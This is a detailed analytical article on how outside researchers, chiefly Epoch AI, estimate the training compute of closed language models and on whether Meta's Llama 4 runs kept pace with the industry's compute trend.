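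Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, shows how imprecise a compute estimate based on cost can be. Comments from Anthropic suggested that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From that, Epoch AI estimated that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range. Epoch's latest point estimate, 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is the geometric mean of those two bounds.

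At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the 30.84 million hours on the model card for Llama 3.1 405B would have cost $62 million. That is also a few tens of millions, so the phrase is too imprecise to determine whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet took more or less compute than the 405B model. A developer's figure may also leave out failed runs or post-training, and a company that owns its chips can assign almost any hourly price to them.

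Some developers describe a model's compute relative to another model's. Inflection AI said Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Any error in the GPT-4 estimate would carry over to this figure. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute Inflection had reported for Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 beat that model on a range of tests.

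### Benchmark imputation

When a developer discloses nothing useful about a model's training compute, researchers have only its test scores to work from. Models trained with more compute generally score higher, so benchmark imputation estimates a model's compute from its scores.

Epoch AI starts by collecting scores on tests such as MMLU and GPQA, both for the closed models and for models whose training compute is known. For each test, it then fits a sigmoid to the models with known compute. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts flat, climbs, and flattens again as scores approach the maximum. Its simplest form is:

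score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (ln C − m)))

Here the score is a fraction between 0 and 1, C is training compute, m sets the amount of compute at which a model gets half the questions right, and k is the steepness of the climb. Solving for compute gives the formula for imputation:

ln C = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Each test gives an estimate of a closed model's compute. Epoch AI takes the median of the estimates from all the tests available for that model, so one unusual result has little effect.

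Old, easy tests are also poor evidence under this formula, because raising a score from 90% to 95% changes the estimate of ln C almost four times as much as raising it from 50% to 55%. Once every leading model scores above 90%, a few badly worded questions can change the compute estimate by a large factor.

The choice of reference models matters even more. Epoch AI expected closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score higher than the Llama 3 family for the same training compute. It therefore drew a curve of score against compute through the Llama 3 models alone and kept only reference models that were on or above it.

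The Llama models thus help set the scale for closed models because they are among the reference points and determine which other models qualify. An imputed figure is best read as the pre-training compute that a model about as efficient as the reference set would need to reach the same scores. If the reference models' totals come from 6ND and leave out attention and post-training, the closed model's figure effectively leaves them out too, regardless of how much compute its developer used for them.

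In 2025 Epoch AI put GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exactly the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. This match mostly reflects the two models' nearly identical test scores, because Epoch inferred GPT-4o's compute from scores, using a method calibrated partly on the 405B model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o has 129.3 points and the 405B model has 129.1.

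### How large are the errors?

Epoch AI tested imputation by leaving out a model with known compute, fitting the curves without it, and estimating its compute from its scores. In a second version of the test, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model | Left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | this model | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6× too high |
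| Qwen2 | this model | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1× too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | this model | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9× too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | this model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5× too low |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 family | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1× too low |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 family | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2× too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3 family | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2× too high |

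(Epoch AI doesn't name the individual models in the family test, but their compute totals identify them.)

Epoch AI reports a mean error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The simple average of the seven errors in the table is also 2.2. This accuracy is respectable for a method that needs no information from the developer, but the figure comes from only six different models, three of them Meta's.

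The estimate for the 405B model depends on which other models are in the reference set. It was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the fit included the smaller Llama models and 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.8 times as much, when it excluded them, although the 405B model's own scores were the same in both cases.

The table also contains no model larger than the 405B, so it can't show how imputation performs beyond 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, where many of the interesting closed models are. To estimate them, Epoch AI has to extend the curves past the largest model in its test, into the region where scores flatten out.

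Imputed figures may be badly wrong. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as the largest model in its GPT series, Epoch AI's 2025 list gave an imputed figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The later table has 3.8 × 10²⁶, about six times as much. If the newer figure is right, the imputed one was too low by more than the 90% interval allows.

### Why efficient models come out too high

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V2, a mixture of experts, with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Imputation gives 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount the reference models would have needed to match its scores, because the method doesn't account for DeepSeek getting more out of each operation. The error from this cause is the ratio of a model's efficiency to that of the reference set. A model that is three times as efficient gets an estimate three times too high, and a less efficient model, which GPT-4.5 may be, gets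 one that is too low.

Training efficiency varies a lot even among models of the same age. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 72B in September 2024, two months after Llama 3.1 405B. It scores 129.4 on Epoch AI's index, slightly more than the 405B model, but Epoch AI puts its training compute at 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of the 405B model's. If a closed model from late 2024 scored 129, the score alone wouldn't show which of the two it was closer to in training compute.

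Efficiency also improves over time as developers find better architectures, data and training methods. If it improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed to reach a fixed score after t years is:

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

If efficiency triples every year, a model that matches Llama 3.1 405B one year later needs 3.8 × 10²⁵ / 3 = 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates a faster improvement of about sixfold a year, which lowers the requirement to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the 405B model's compute without correcting for its age would give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in both cases, an overestimate by a factor of 3 or 6. After two years, the factor would grow to 9 or 36.

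This approach can be tried on Scout and Maverick, because their true compute is known and Meta tested them alongside two Llama 3.1 models, the 70B and 405B, before fine-tuning. For each of the five tests compared earlier, from MMLU to TydiQA, one can draw a sigmoid of score against compute through the two Llama 3.1 models and use it to estimate a Llama 4 model's compute from its score. This is a much cruder version of Epoch AI's method, with only two reference models.

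| | Lowest of five tests (FLOP) | Median (FLOP) | Highest of five tests (FLOP) | 6ND (FLOP) | Median compared with 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 3× too high |
| Maverick | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 23× too high |

Meta released Scout and Maverick about eight and a half months after Llama 3.1. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would have improved by a factor of 3.5 in that time, which is enough to explain Scout's result but far too little to explain Maverick's. Distillation from Behemoth and Maverick's much larger number of total parameters probably explain much of the rest.

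Maverick's median equals the estimate for Behemoth. The match is a coincidence, but it illustrates the problem that scores can't distinguish a large training run from a small one with a very good teacher model.

Epoch AI recognized that algorithmic progress would probably make imputed figures too high for newer models, so it didn't impute one for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It still listed the model as above 10²⁵ FLOP because the model did at least as well as its predecessor and Google had plenty of hardware.

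Epoch AI also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, whose scores depend on more than pre-training. Scores can rise without better pre-training. According to Anthropic figures reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index.

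On Epoch AI's similar index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 12 points ahead of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.1 405B is 6.4 points ahead of Llama 3 70B and took roughly five to six times the compute to train. Imputing compute from Llama's progress would therefore have given Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than ten times the compute of its predecessor. Epoch AI's actual estimates are 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

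Imputed compute figures can't be used to measure how quickly efficiency improves, because the method assumes that a closed model is as efficient as its reference models. It therefore counts any efficiency gain over those models as extra compute.

### The estimates side by side

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* now uses three main confidence labels. A "Confident" figure should be accurate within a factor of 3, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 30, in either direction. The older labels were "High-precision", "Low-precision" and "Speculative".

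The table gives the latest figures. The descriptions of how the closed models' figures were estimated come from the 2025 list, because the newer tables give only values and labels.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Llama 3.1 405B | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.6× | Likely | hardware and duration |
| GPT-4o | blank (was 3.8 × 10²⁵) | – | Speculative | was imputed |
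| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ (was 6.4 × 10²⁵) | 10× | Likely | old figure imputed; new basis not listed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.9× | Likely | stated cost |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7× | Speculative | not listed |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ (was 4.6 × 10²⁶) | 9× | Likely | hardware, duration and company statements |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 13× | Speculative | not listed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1× | Confident | parameters and tokens |
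| Llama 4 Scout | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.11× | Likely | parameters and tokens |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.06× | Likely | parameters and tokens |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.4× | High-precision (2025 list) | parameters and tokens |

As with GPT-4o, Epoch AI no longer lists its 2025 estimates for GPT-4 Turbo (2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP), Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6 × 10²⁵), Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶) and Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0 × 10²⁵). The first two were imputed. Epoch AI based the Claude estimates mainly on how much Anthropic was likely to have scaled up since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Older articles and charts may still cite these numbers.

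Newer closed models often have no published compute estimate. In a table that runs to June 2026, Epoch AI gives no training compute for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5, though it labels the first two "Likely" and the third "Confident". These labels can also refer to other parts of a model's record, so readers can't infer anything about compute from a label without a compute figure.

Taken literally, the labels allow very wide ranges. GPT-5's would allow from 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as Maverick, to 2.0 × 10²⁷, about 50 times the 405B model. For Meta's models, the ranges are often wider than necessary. Maverick's label, "Likely", would allow a total as high as 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than its chips could have performed in the listed GPU-hours even at their theoretical FP8 peak.

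Even well-documented models can have more than one figure in Epoch AI's records. The imputation test used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Llama 3 70B, in line with 6ND, while the newer tables list 7.9 × 10²⁴. This 25% difference is small compared with the uncertainty about closed models, but it would matter when comparing two Llama models.

### Anthropic says outsiders guess too high

In December 2026 Anthropic gave the first useful check on estimates for its recent models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan also led the 2020 scaling-law paper behind the 6ND rule.

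Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who also co-wrote that paper, made the same point on the same day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports his view that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. If Anthropic is right, imputation would overestimate training compute more for Claude models than for others, and Kaplan's correction wouldn't apply to OpenAI's or Google's models.

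The statement gives an upper limit for most of the models but no figure for any of them. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes Kaplan's post as adding that many models used "considerably less". The discussion also cites a clarification from McCandlish that the totals include post-training, which makes the limit stricter than one on pre-training alone.

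In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He had previously estimated 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series using a different method from Epoch AI's. He estimated the number of active parameters from the price of using the models, then assumed a ratio of training tokens to parameters.

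His original inputs were about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each of them. By the 6ND rule:

6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

After Anthropic's announcement, he lowered the parameters to about 450 billion and the ratio to 60, which gives:

6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Together, these two modest-looking changes cut the compute estimate by a factor of four. In this method, the number of parameters also determines the number of tokens, so overestimating model size by 40% nearly doubles the compute estimate. Nesov chose the new inputs to fit under Anthropic's ceiling, so his revised figure isn't independent evidence for that ceiling.

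Kaplan's statement doesn't directly contradict anything in the table, because the only Claude model there dates from 2025. But it makes the withdrawn estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 look too high, since most of Anthropic's stronger models from the following year used less compute than that. Imputation also tends to overestimate. Five of the seven results in Epoch AI's test were too high, and efficiency gains make the overestimates larger for newer models.

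Anthropic supported a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point in California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, because the higher threshold could exclude capable models. The EU's threshold is also 10²⁵.

### Which comparisons hold up?

Any closed model's figure could be wrong by a factor of 2, the average error in Epoch AI's test, or by a factor of 5, the top of the 90% interval. The test covered only imputation, but these factors are also a reasonable guide for estimates based on partly known hardware or a vague statement of cost.

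| Comparison | Survives a 2× error? | Survives a 5× error? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 each took more than Llama 3.1 405B | yes | yes |
| GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 each took more than Behemoth | yes | barely |
| GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each took less than Llama 3.1 405B | no | no |
| GPT-5 took more than Llama 3.1 405B | no | no |
| Every closed model with a figure took more than Maverick | yes | yes |
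| Every closed model with a figure took more than Scout | yes | no |

The first row depends on Epoch AI's revision of GPT-4.5's figure. With the old imputed figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even a twofold overestimate would erase GPT-4.5's lead over the 405B model. Grok 3's lead is better supported, because both of Epoch AI's figures for it are at least nine times the 405B model's total.

If the Grok 3 estimate in the second row were five times too high, the true figure would be 7.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Behemoth would have taken to train on 40 trillion tokens. Behemoth's token count is uncertain, and at the highest published estimates, its training compute would exceed that lower figure for Grok 3.

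The training compute estimates for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 are all within a factor of 2 of the 405B model's figure. They are precise enough to suggest that the four runs were broadly similar in size, but not to rank them. Given its label, GPT-5's estimate only weakly supports including it in that group.

Maverick's training compute is safely below the closed models' figures only if it excludes the training of Behemoth, its teacher model. GPT-4 has the lowest figure of the closed models, and even a fifth of it is 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above the 3.3 × 10²⁴ at the top of Maverick's range. Including Behemoth's training would put Maverick's total above the figures for GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

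Comparing two closed models is harder than comparing one with the 405B model, because both figures are seriously uncertain instead of just one. If each figure has an independent error of up to fivefold at the 90% level, their ratio can be off by 5^√2, or nearly tenfold. GPT-4.5's figure is 5.8 times GPT-5's, which is within that range, so these figures alone don't establish that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5. Errors partly cancel when both figures come from the same imputation curves, but not when one comes from hardware and the other from scores.

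Anthropic's ceiling implies, without any outside estimate, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 2.6 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, including post-training. They are far more capable than the 405B model, and most of the difference in capability must come from something other than the size of the training run.

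## Did Meta's runs keep up with the trend line?

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Meta's training compute grew far faster than that in the year before Llama 3.1 405B and far slower in the eight months after it. Whether Meta kept up therefore depends on the starting date and on what the trend line measures.

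### How Epoch AI draws the line

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI counted a model as a frontier model if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. It now uses the top five. A model stays in the data after larger ones overtake it, so the data include every run that was near the record at the time.

It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

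Here C is training compute, t is the release date in years, and a and b are chosen to give the best fit. Compute grows by a factor of 10^b per year, so growth of 5× a year corresponds to a slope b of about 0.7. On the logarithmic scale, a model with twice the trend-line compute is as far from the line as a model with half of it. Without the logarithm, the few largest recent runs would almost entirely determine the fit.

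For the 2024 intervals, Epoch AI drew random samples from its own list of models, with repeats, and refitted the line to each sample. These intervals measure only the uncertainty in the slope, and a single model can lie much further from the line than that uncertainty implies.

The 2024 analysis applied the method to several sets of models:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
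| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× |
| Frontier models, recent years only | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| Largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× |
| Meta's largest models | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1× | 4.8× to 10.1× |

(Epoch AI labels the last two intervals 90% in one place and 80% in another. The third row leaves out two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which spent most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3×.)

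Epoch AI summarized all this as growth of 4–5× a year. Its current figure is 5×, which mostly reflects a narrower choice of models rather than an acceleration. The current line covers only language models since 2020, and the 2024 analysis had already found 5.0× for nearly the same set. A later update, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, gives 4.8×. The switch from ten models to five has little effect, because the 2024 slope for frontier models stayed between 5.15× and 5.44× for every cutoff from five to twenty.

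The starting year matters more. Training compute for language models grew about 9.5× a year on average from 2017 to 2024. That average is high because language models began far below the largest AI systems of other kinds and caught up around 2020. A trend line starting in 2017 would mix that catch-up with the slower growth that followed.

Epoch AI also checked whether the trend could have predicted later models from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Growth of 4× a year gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and 5× gives 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5 × 10²⁵. The test was easier to pass because the data used to estimate the growth rates included that model. With only the data available before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have had to choose between 3.2× and 6.9× a year, which give from 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the same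 date.

### The largest known run

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to an estimate that Epoch AI classes as speculative. Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions suggestions that xAI had already completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but calls them dubious.

No later run has a larger published figure. The obvious candidate is Grok 5, which was due in the first quarter of 2026. It was still unreleased in early December, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Elon Musk said in April that his company's Colossus II data center was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he didn't say which would become Grok 5. In November he suggested Grok 5 might need another two or three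 months. Neither parameter count is enough to estimate training compute.

Larger runs may well exist, since the likeliest record holders are recent closed models with undisclosed compute.

### Meta's growth depends on the endpoints

Meta trained Llama 2 70B, its largest model of 2023, on 2 trillion tokens, using 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Llama 3.1 405B took 45 times as much compute a year later. Meta's paper gives the ratio as "almost 50×". If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, it took 1.4 times as much compute as the 405B model.

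To turn two runs into an annual rate, divide the later total by the earlier one and take the root for the time between them:

growth per year = (C₂ / C₁)^(1/t)

| From | To | Time | Ratio | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | 12.2 months | 45× to 50× | 43× to 47× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Behemoth, 30 trillion tokens | 8.4 months | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| Llama 2 70B | Behemoth, 30 trillion tokens | 20.6 months | 62× to 68× | 11× to 12× |
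| Llama 3.1 405B | Behemoth, 20 trillion tokens | 8.4 months | 0.9× | 0.9× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Behemoth, 60 trillion tokens | 8.4 months | 2.7× | 4.2× |

Meta's training compute therefore grew at either twice the industry's rate or a third of it. The second and third rows use the same figures for Behemoth and differ only in the earlier model it is compared with.

Because of the exponent 1/t, an error in the ratio between two runs affects the annual rate more when the gap is short. If the ratio is wrong by a factor of 2, the annual rate is wrong by 2.7× over a gap of 8.4 months, 1.5× over 20.6 months, and 1.15× over five years. Behemoth's token count is uncertain by about a factor of 2, so the last step could have been anything from a slight decline to growth within Epoch AI's interval. But growth of 4× or more would require 60 trillion tokens, the top of Patel and colleagues' unsourced range.

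The date is uncertain as well. Counting from mid-July 2025, when training was reportedly over, lowers the rate from 1.6× to 1.4×.

Even five models are too few to estimate a growth rate precisely. Epoch AI fitted a line to OpenAI's five flagship GPT models and estimated that training compute grew 10.9× a year, with an interval from 4.0× to 62.6×. When it included all of OpenAI's largest models, the estimate was 5.3×.

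Measuring from Llama 2 also makes Meta's growth look more impressive, because Llama 2 was well behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times as much as Llama 2. Most of Meta's rapid growth over the following year was catching up, as language models in general had done before 2020, and no company could sustain that rate once it had reached the frontier.

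### Where the trend would have put Llama 4

The trend can also be projected forward to April 5, 2025, when Meta announced Llama 4, and compared with Behemoth. That takes a starting model with compute C₀ and a growth rate g:

C(t) = C₀ × g^t

Starting from Llama 3.1 405B, t is 0.70 years, so 5× annual growth would multiply compute by 3.1. Starting from GPT-4, t is 2.06 years, and the same growth rate would multiply compute by 28.

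| Starting model | At 4× a year (FLOP) | At 5× a year (FLOP) | At 6× a year (FLOP) | 5× figure compared with Behemoth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.3× |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 8.4 × 10²⁶ | 11× |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 14× |

All three rows use the same growth rates, but their estimates of Behemoth's shortfall differ by up to a factor of six because they start from different models. At the same growth rate, the ratio between two projections stays constant. Growth of 5× per year from GPT-4 reaches 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2024, five times what Meta used for the 405B model. A projection that starts from the 405B model leaves that fivefold gap out of Behemoth's shortfall.

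GPT-4 is a harsh standard, because it set a record for training compute when it came out, and a fitted line passes through the middle of the leading models, not along their upper edge. The 405B model is a generous standard, though less generous than the table suggests, because only Gemini 1.0 Ultra had a higher figure on Epoch AI's list in July 2024. The whole field had fallen behind a line drawn through GPT-4, and Meta was near the front of the field.

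Measuring all of Meta's models against one line gives a better picture than either projection:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 5× line through GPT-4 on that date (FLOP) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 44× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 5× |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 11× |

Moving the trend line up or down would change every number in the last column by the same factor and leave the ratios between them unchanged. Meta closed most of its gap in one year, and then the gap grew by a factor of 2.3 in eight months. That is the same 2.3 as in the projection from the 405B model, and it measures how far Meta fell behind the trend since its last big run.

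Meta's largest run can also be compared with released models, without a projection. By April 2025, xAI had released Grok 3 and OpenAI had released GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's latest estimates of their training compute are 3.5 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, respectively. Both estimates are between the projections from the 405B model and from GPT-4, and both are about seven times Behemoth's training compute. Even if they are too high by a factor of 2 or 3, Meta's largest run was well behind.

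### What Zuckerberg told investors

Meta had expected to do much better. On July 31, 2024, eight days after releasing the 405B model, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Llama 4 would likely need "almost 10x more" compute than Llama 3, and that Meta aimed to make it the most advanced model in the industry in 2025 (Meta, *Second Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call*, 2024; Fortune, 2024).

Three months later, on Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), he said Meta was training the Llama 4 models on a cluster "bigger than 100k H100s", larger than any he had seen reported elsewhere. He expected the smaller models to be ready first, early in 2025.

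If "Llama 3" meant the 405B model, ten times its compute is 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Behemoth's 5.2 × 10²⁵ is about a seventh of that. He may have meant the whole family, but the forecast would still be too high. The three Llama 3.1 models took about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP together, and Behemoth, Scout and Maverick took about 5.8 × 10²⁵, which is 1.3 times as much, or at most 1.4 times with the extra forward passes for distillation. If he was including experiments and failed runs, nobody outside Meta can check the forecast, since Meta publishes no compute figure for them.

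The forecast was ahead of the trend but not absurd. At 5× a year, tenfold growth takes 17 months, so a Llama 4 of that size would have been on trend in December 2025 rather than April. But at the 405B run's reported speed of 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 100,000 H100s would reach 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 110 days, or 129 days at that run's lower average speed. Both are shorter than the 157 days between the October call and the Llama 4 announcement. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 also suggest that the number was about right for a leading model in early 2025, though not for Meta's.

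Zuckerberg's statement about the big cluster is harder to fault. He said Meta was training the Llama 4 models on it, but he didn't say that any one model would use all of it. Behemoth's 32,000 GPUs could have been a third of the cluster. At their reported speed, those GPUs would have needed nearly a year to reach 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He was also right that the smaller models would come first, and that they would come early in the year, if April counts as early.

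### Why Llama 4 fell short

Meta may have planned a larger run and never carried it out. A cluster of more than 100,000 H100s is far more than a model of Behemoth's size needs, and Meta tested its software for clusters of that scale on Llama 4. Behemoth is also a poor candidate for the tenfold model. With 288 billion active parameters, it would have had to train on 219 trillion tokens to reach 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about seven passes over a 30-trillion-token data mixture. A developer aiming for that total would have built a bigger model. At Behemoth's ratio of tokens to active parameters, that model would have had about 780 billion active parameters and trained on 81 trillion tokens.

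So the tenfold model was either a separate project or a plan that Meta dropped before it decided on Behemoth's size. The evidence for a separate project is circumstantial. Meta has never announced a Llama 4 model larger than Behemoth, and a big cluster is also useful for running several smaller jobs at once.

Training difficulties have the most reporting behind them of any explanation, but they explain the shortfall poorly. Patel and colleagues and Dow Jones reported on Behemoth's quality, which helps explain why Meta shelved it. Meta had to choose the model's 288 billion active parameters before the run could go wrong. Difficulties could have cut the run short, but even with the 60 trillion tokens in the highest estimate, it would have used only 2.7 times the compute of the 405B model. Training difficulties may explain why nothing larger followed. Alternatively, Meta may have had trouble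 making 100,000 chips work together on one model, which would have pushed it towards a smaller run from the start, though nobody has reported this publicly.

The third possibility is that Meta decided it could get a better model without ten times the compute. Behemoth's numbers partly support this. Behemoth used 29% fewer parameters per token than the 405B model and about 1.9 times as many tokens, so all the growth in compute came from data. The switch to mixtures of experts is also consistent with this explanation, and Zuckerberg had already promised on the October call that Llama 4 would be "much faster".

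On the July call, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said the company was building training capacity that it could move to running its AI products, or to its ranking and recommendation systems, when those uses were worth more. Zuckerberg made his tenfold forecast while arguing that it was better to build capacity too early than too late. A forecast made to justify a construction budget is a weaker commitment than a plan for a particular model. Money wasn't the obstacle, because in October Meta still expected its capital spending to grow significantly in 2025, from $38–40 billion in 2024.

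Other developers made a similar choice soon afterwards. Transformer reports, citing Epoch AI, that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had used roughly a hundred times more than the one before. Transformer's explanation is that reasoning training, in which a finished base model practices on problems, offered comparable gains for far less compute, and that chips were scarce. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000. He said it would be "pretty irresponsible" to tie up about half of a company's chips for three months when it also needs them for users and experiments.

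This shows that a sensible company could have chosen a smaller run in 2025, but not that Meta did so for these reasons. OpenAI's problem was reaching 10²⁷ FLOP, while Meta's forecast was for less than half of that, on a cluster Meta said it already had.

Meta seems to have chosen Behemoth's size deliberately, but the lack of anything after it looks more like a failure. It is unclear whether Meta chose that size because it no longer wanted a tenfold increase in compute or because it planned to make one later.

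### One developer and the industry

Meta's shortfall barely affects the trend line, because the line follows whichever developers have the largest runs, and by early 2025 others had reached the level that Meta had forecast. Behemoth qualifies as a frontier model under the current definition because it was in the top five when Meta announced it. Only Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 then had higher figures on Epoch AI's 2025 list, though Behemoth had only about a seventh of the leaders' compute.

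If Meta had trained only Scout and Maverick, Llama 4 would not have entered the data. This is a weakness of using the trend line to predict what any one company will do. The line is fit to runs chosen for being large, so a developer that scales back drops out of the sample. The slope can stay at 5× while most companies grow more slowly, as long as some company keeps setting records. Anyone who extrapolated the trend from Meta's own last run would have overestimated the training compute of its next model by a factor of 2.3, and anyone who started from another company's record would have overestimated it by more.

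Record-setting training runs are better evidence of whether the industry has slowed. Grok 4 set its record 17 months before December 2026. At 5× a year, the trend would have risen almost tenfold over those months, to 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record grew about 4.3× a year, which is within Epoch AI's interval. If nobody has beaten Grok 4 since, the record grew only 3.1× a year from GPT-3 to December 2026, which is below that interval.

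Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still puts growth at 5× a year and reports that compute among the top five has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5× a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years, which suggests that the trend line is based mostly on models released by about the end of 2025. The 2026 models that would test it have no published compute figures.

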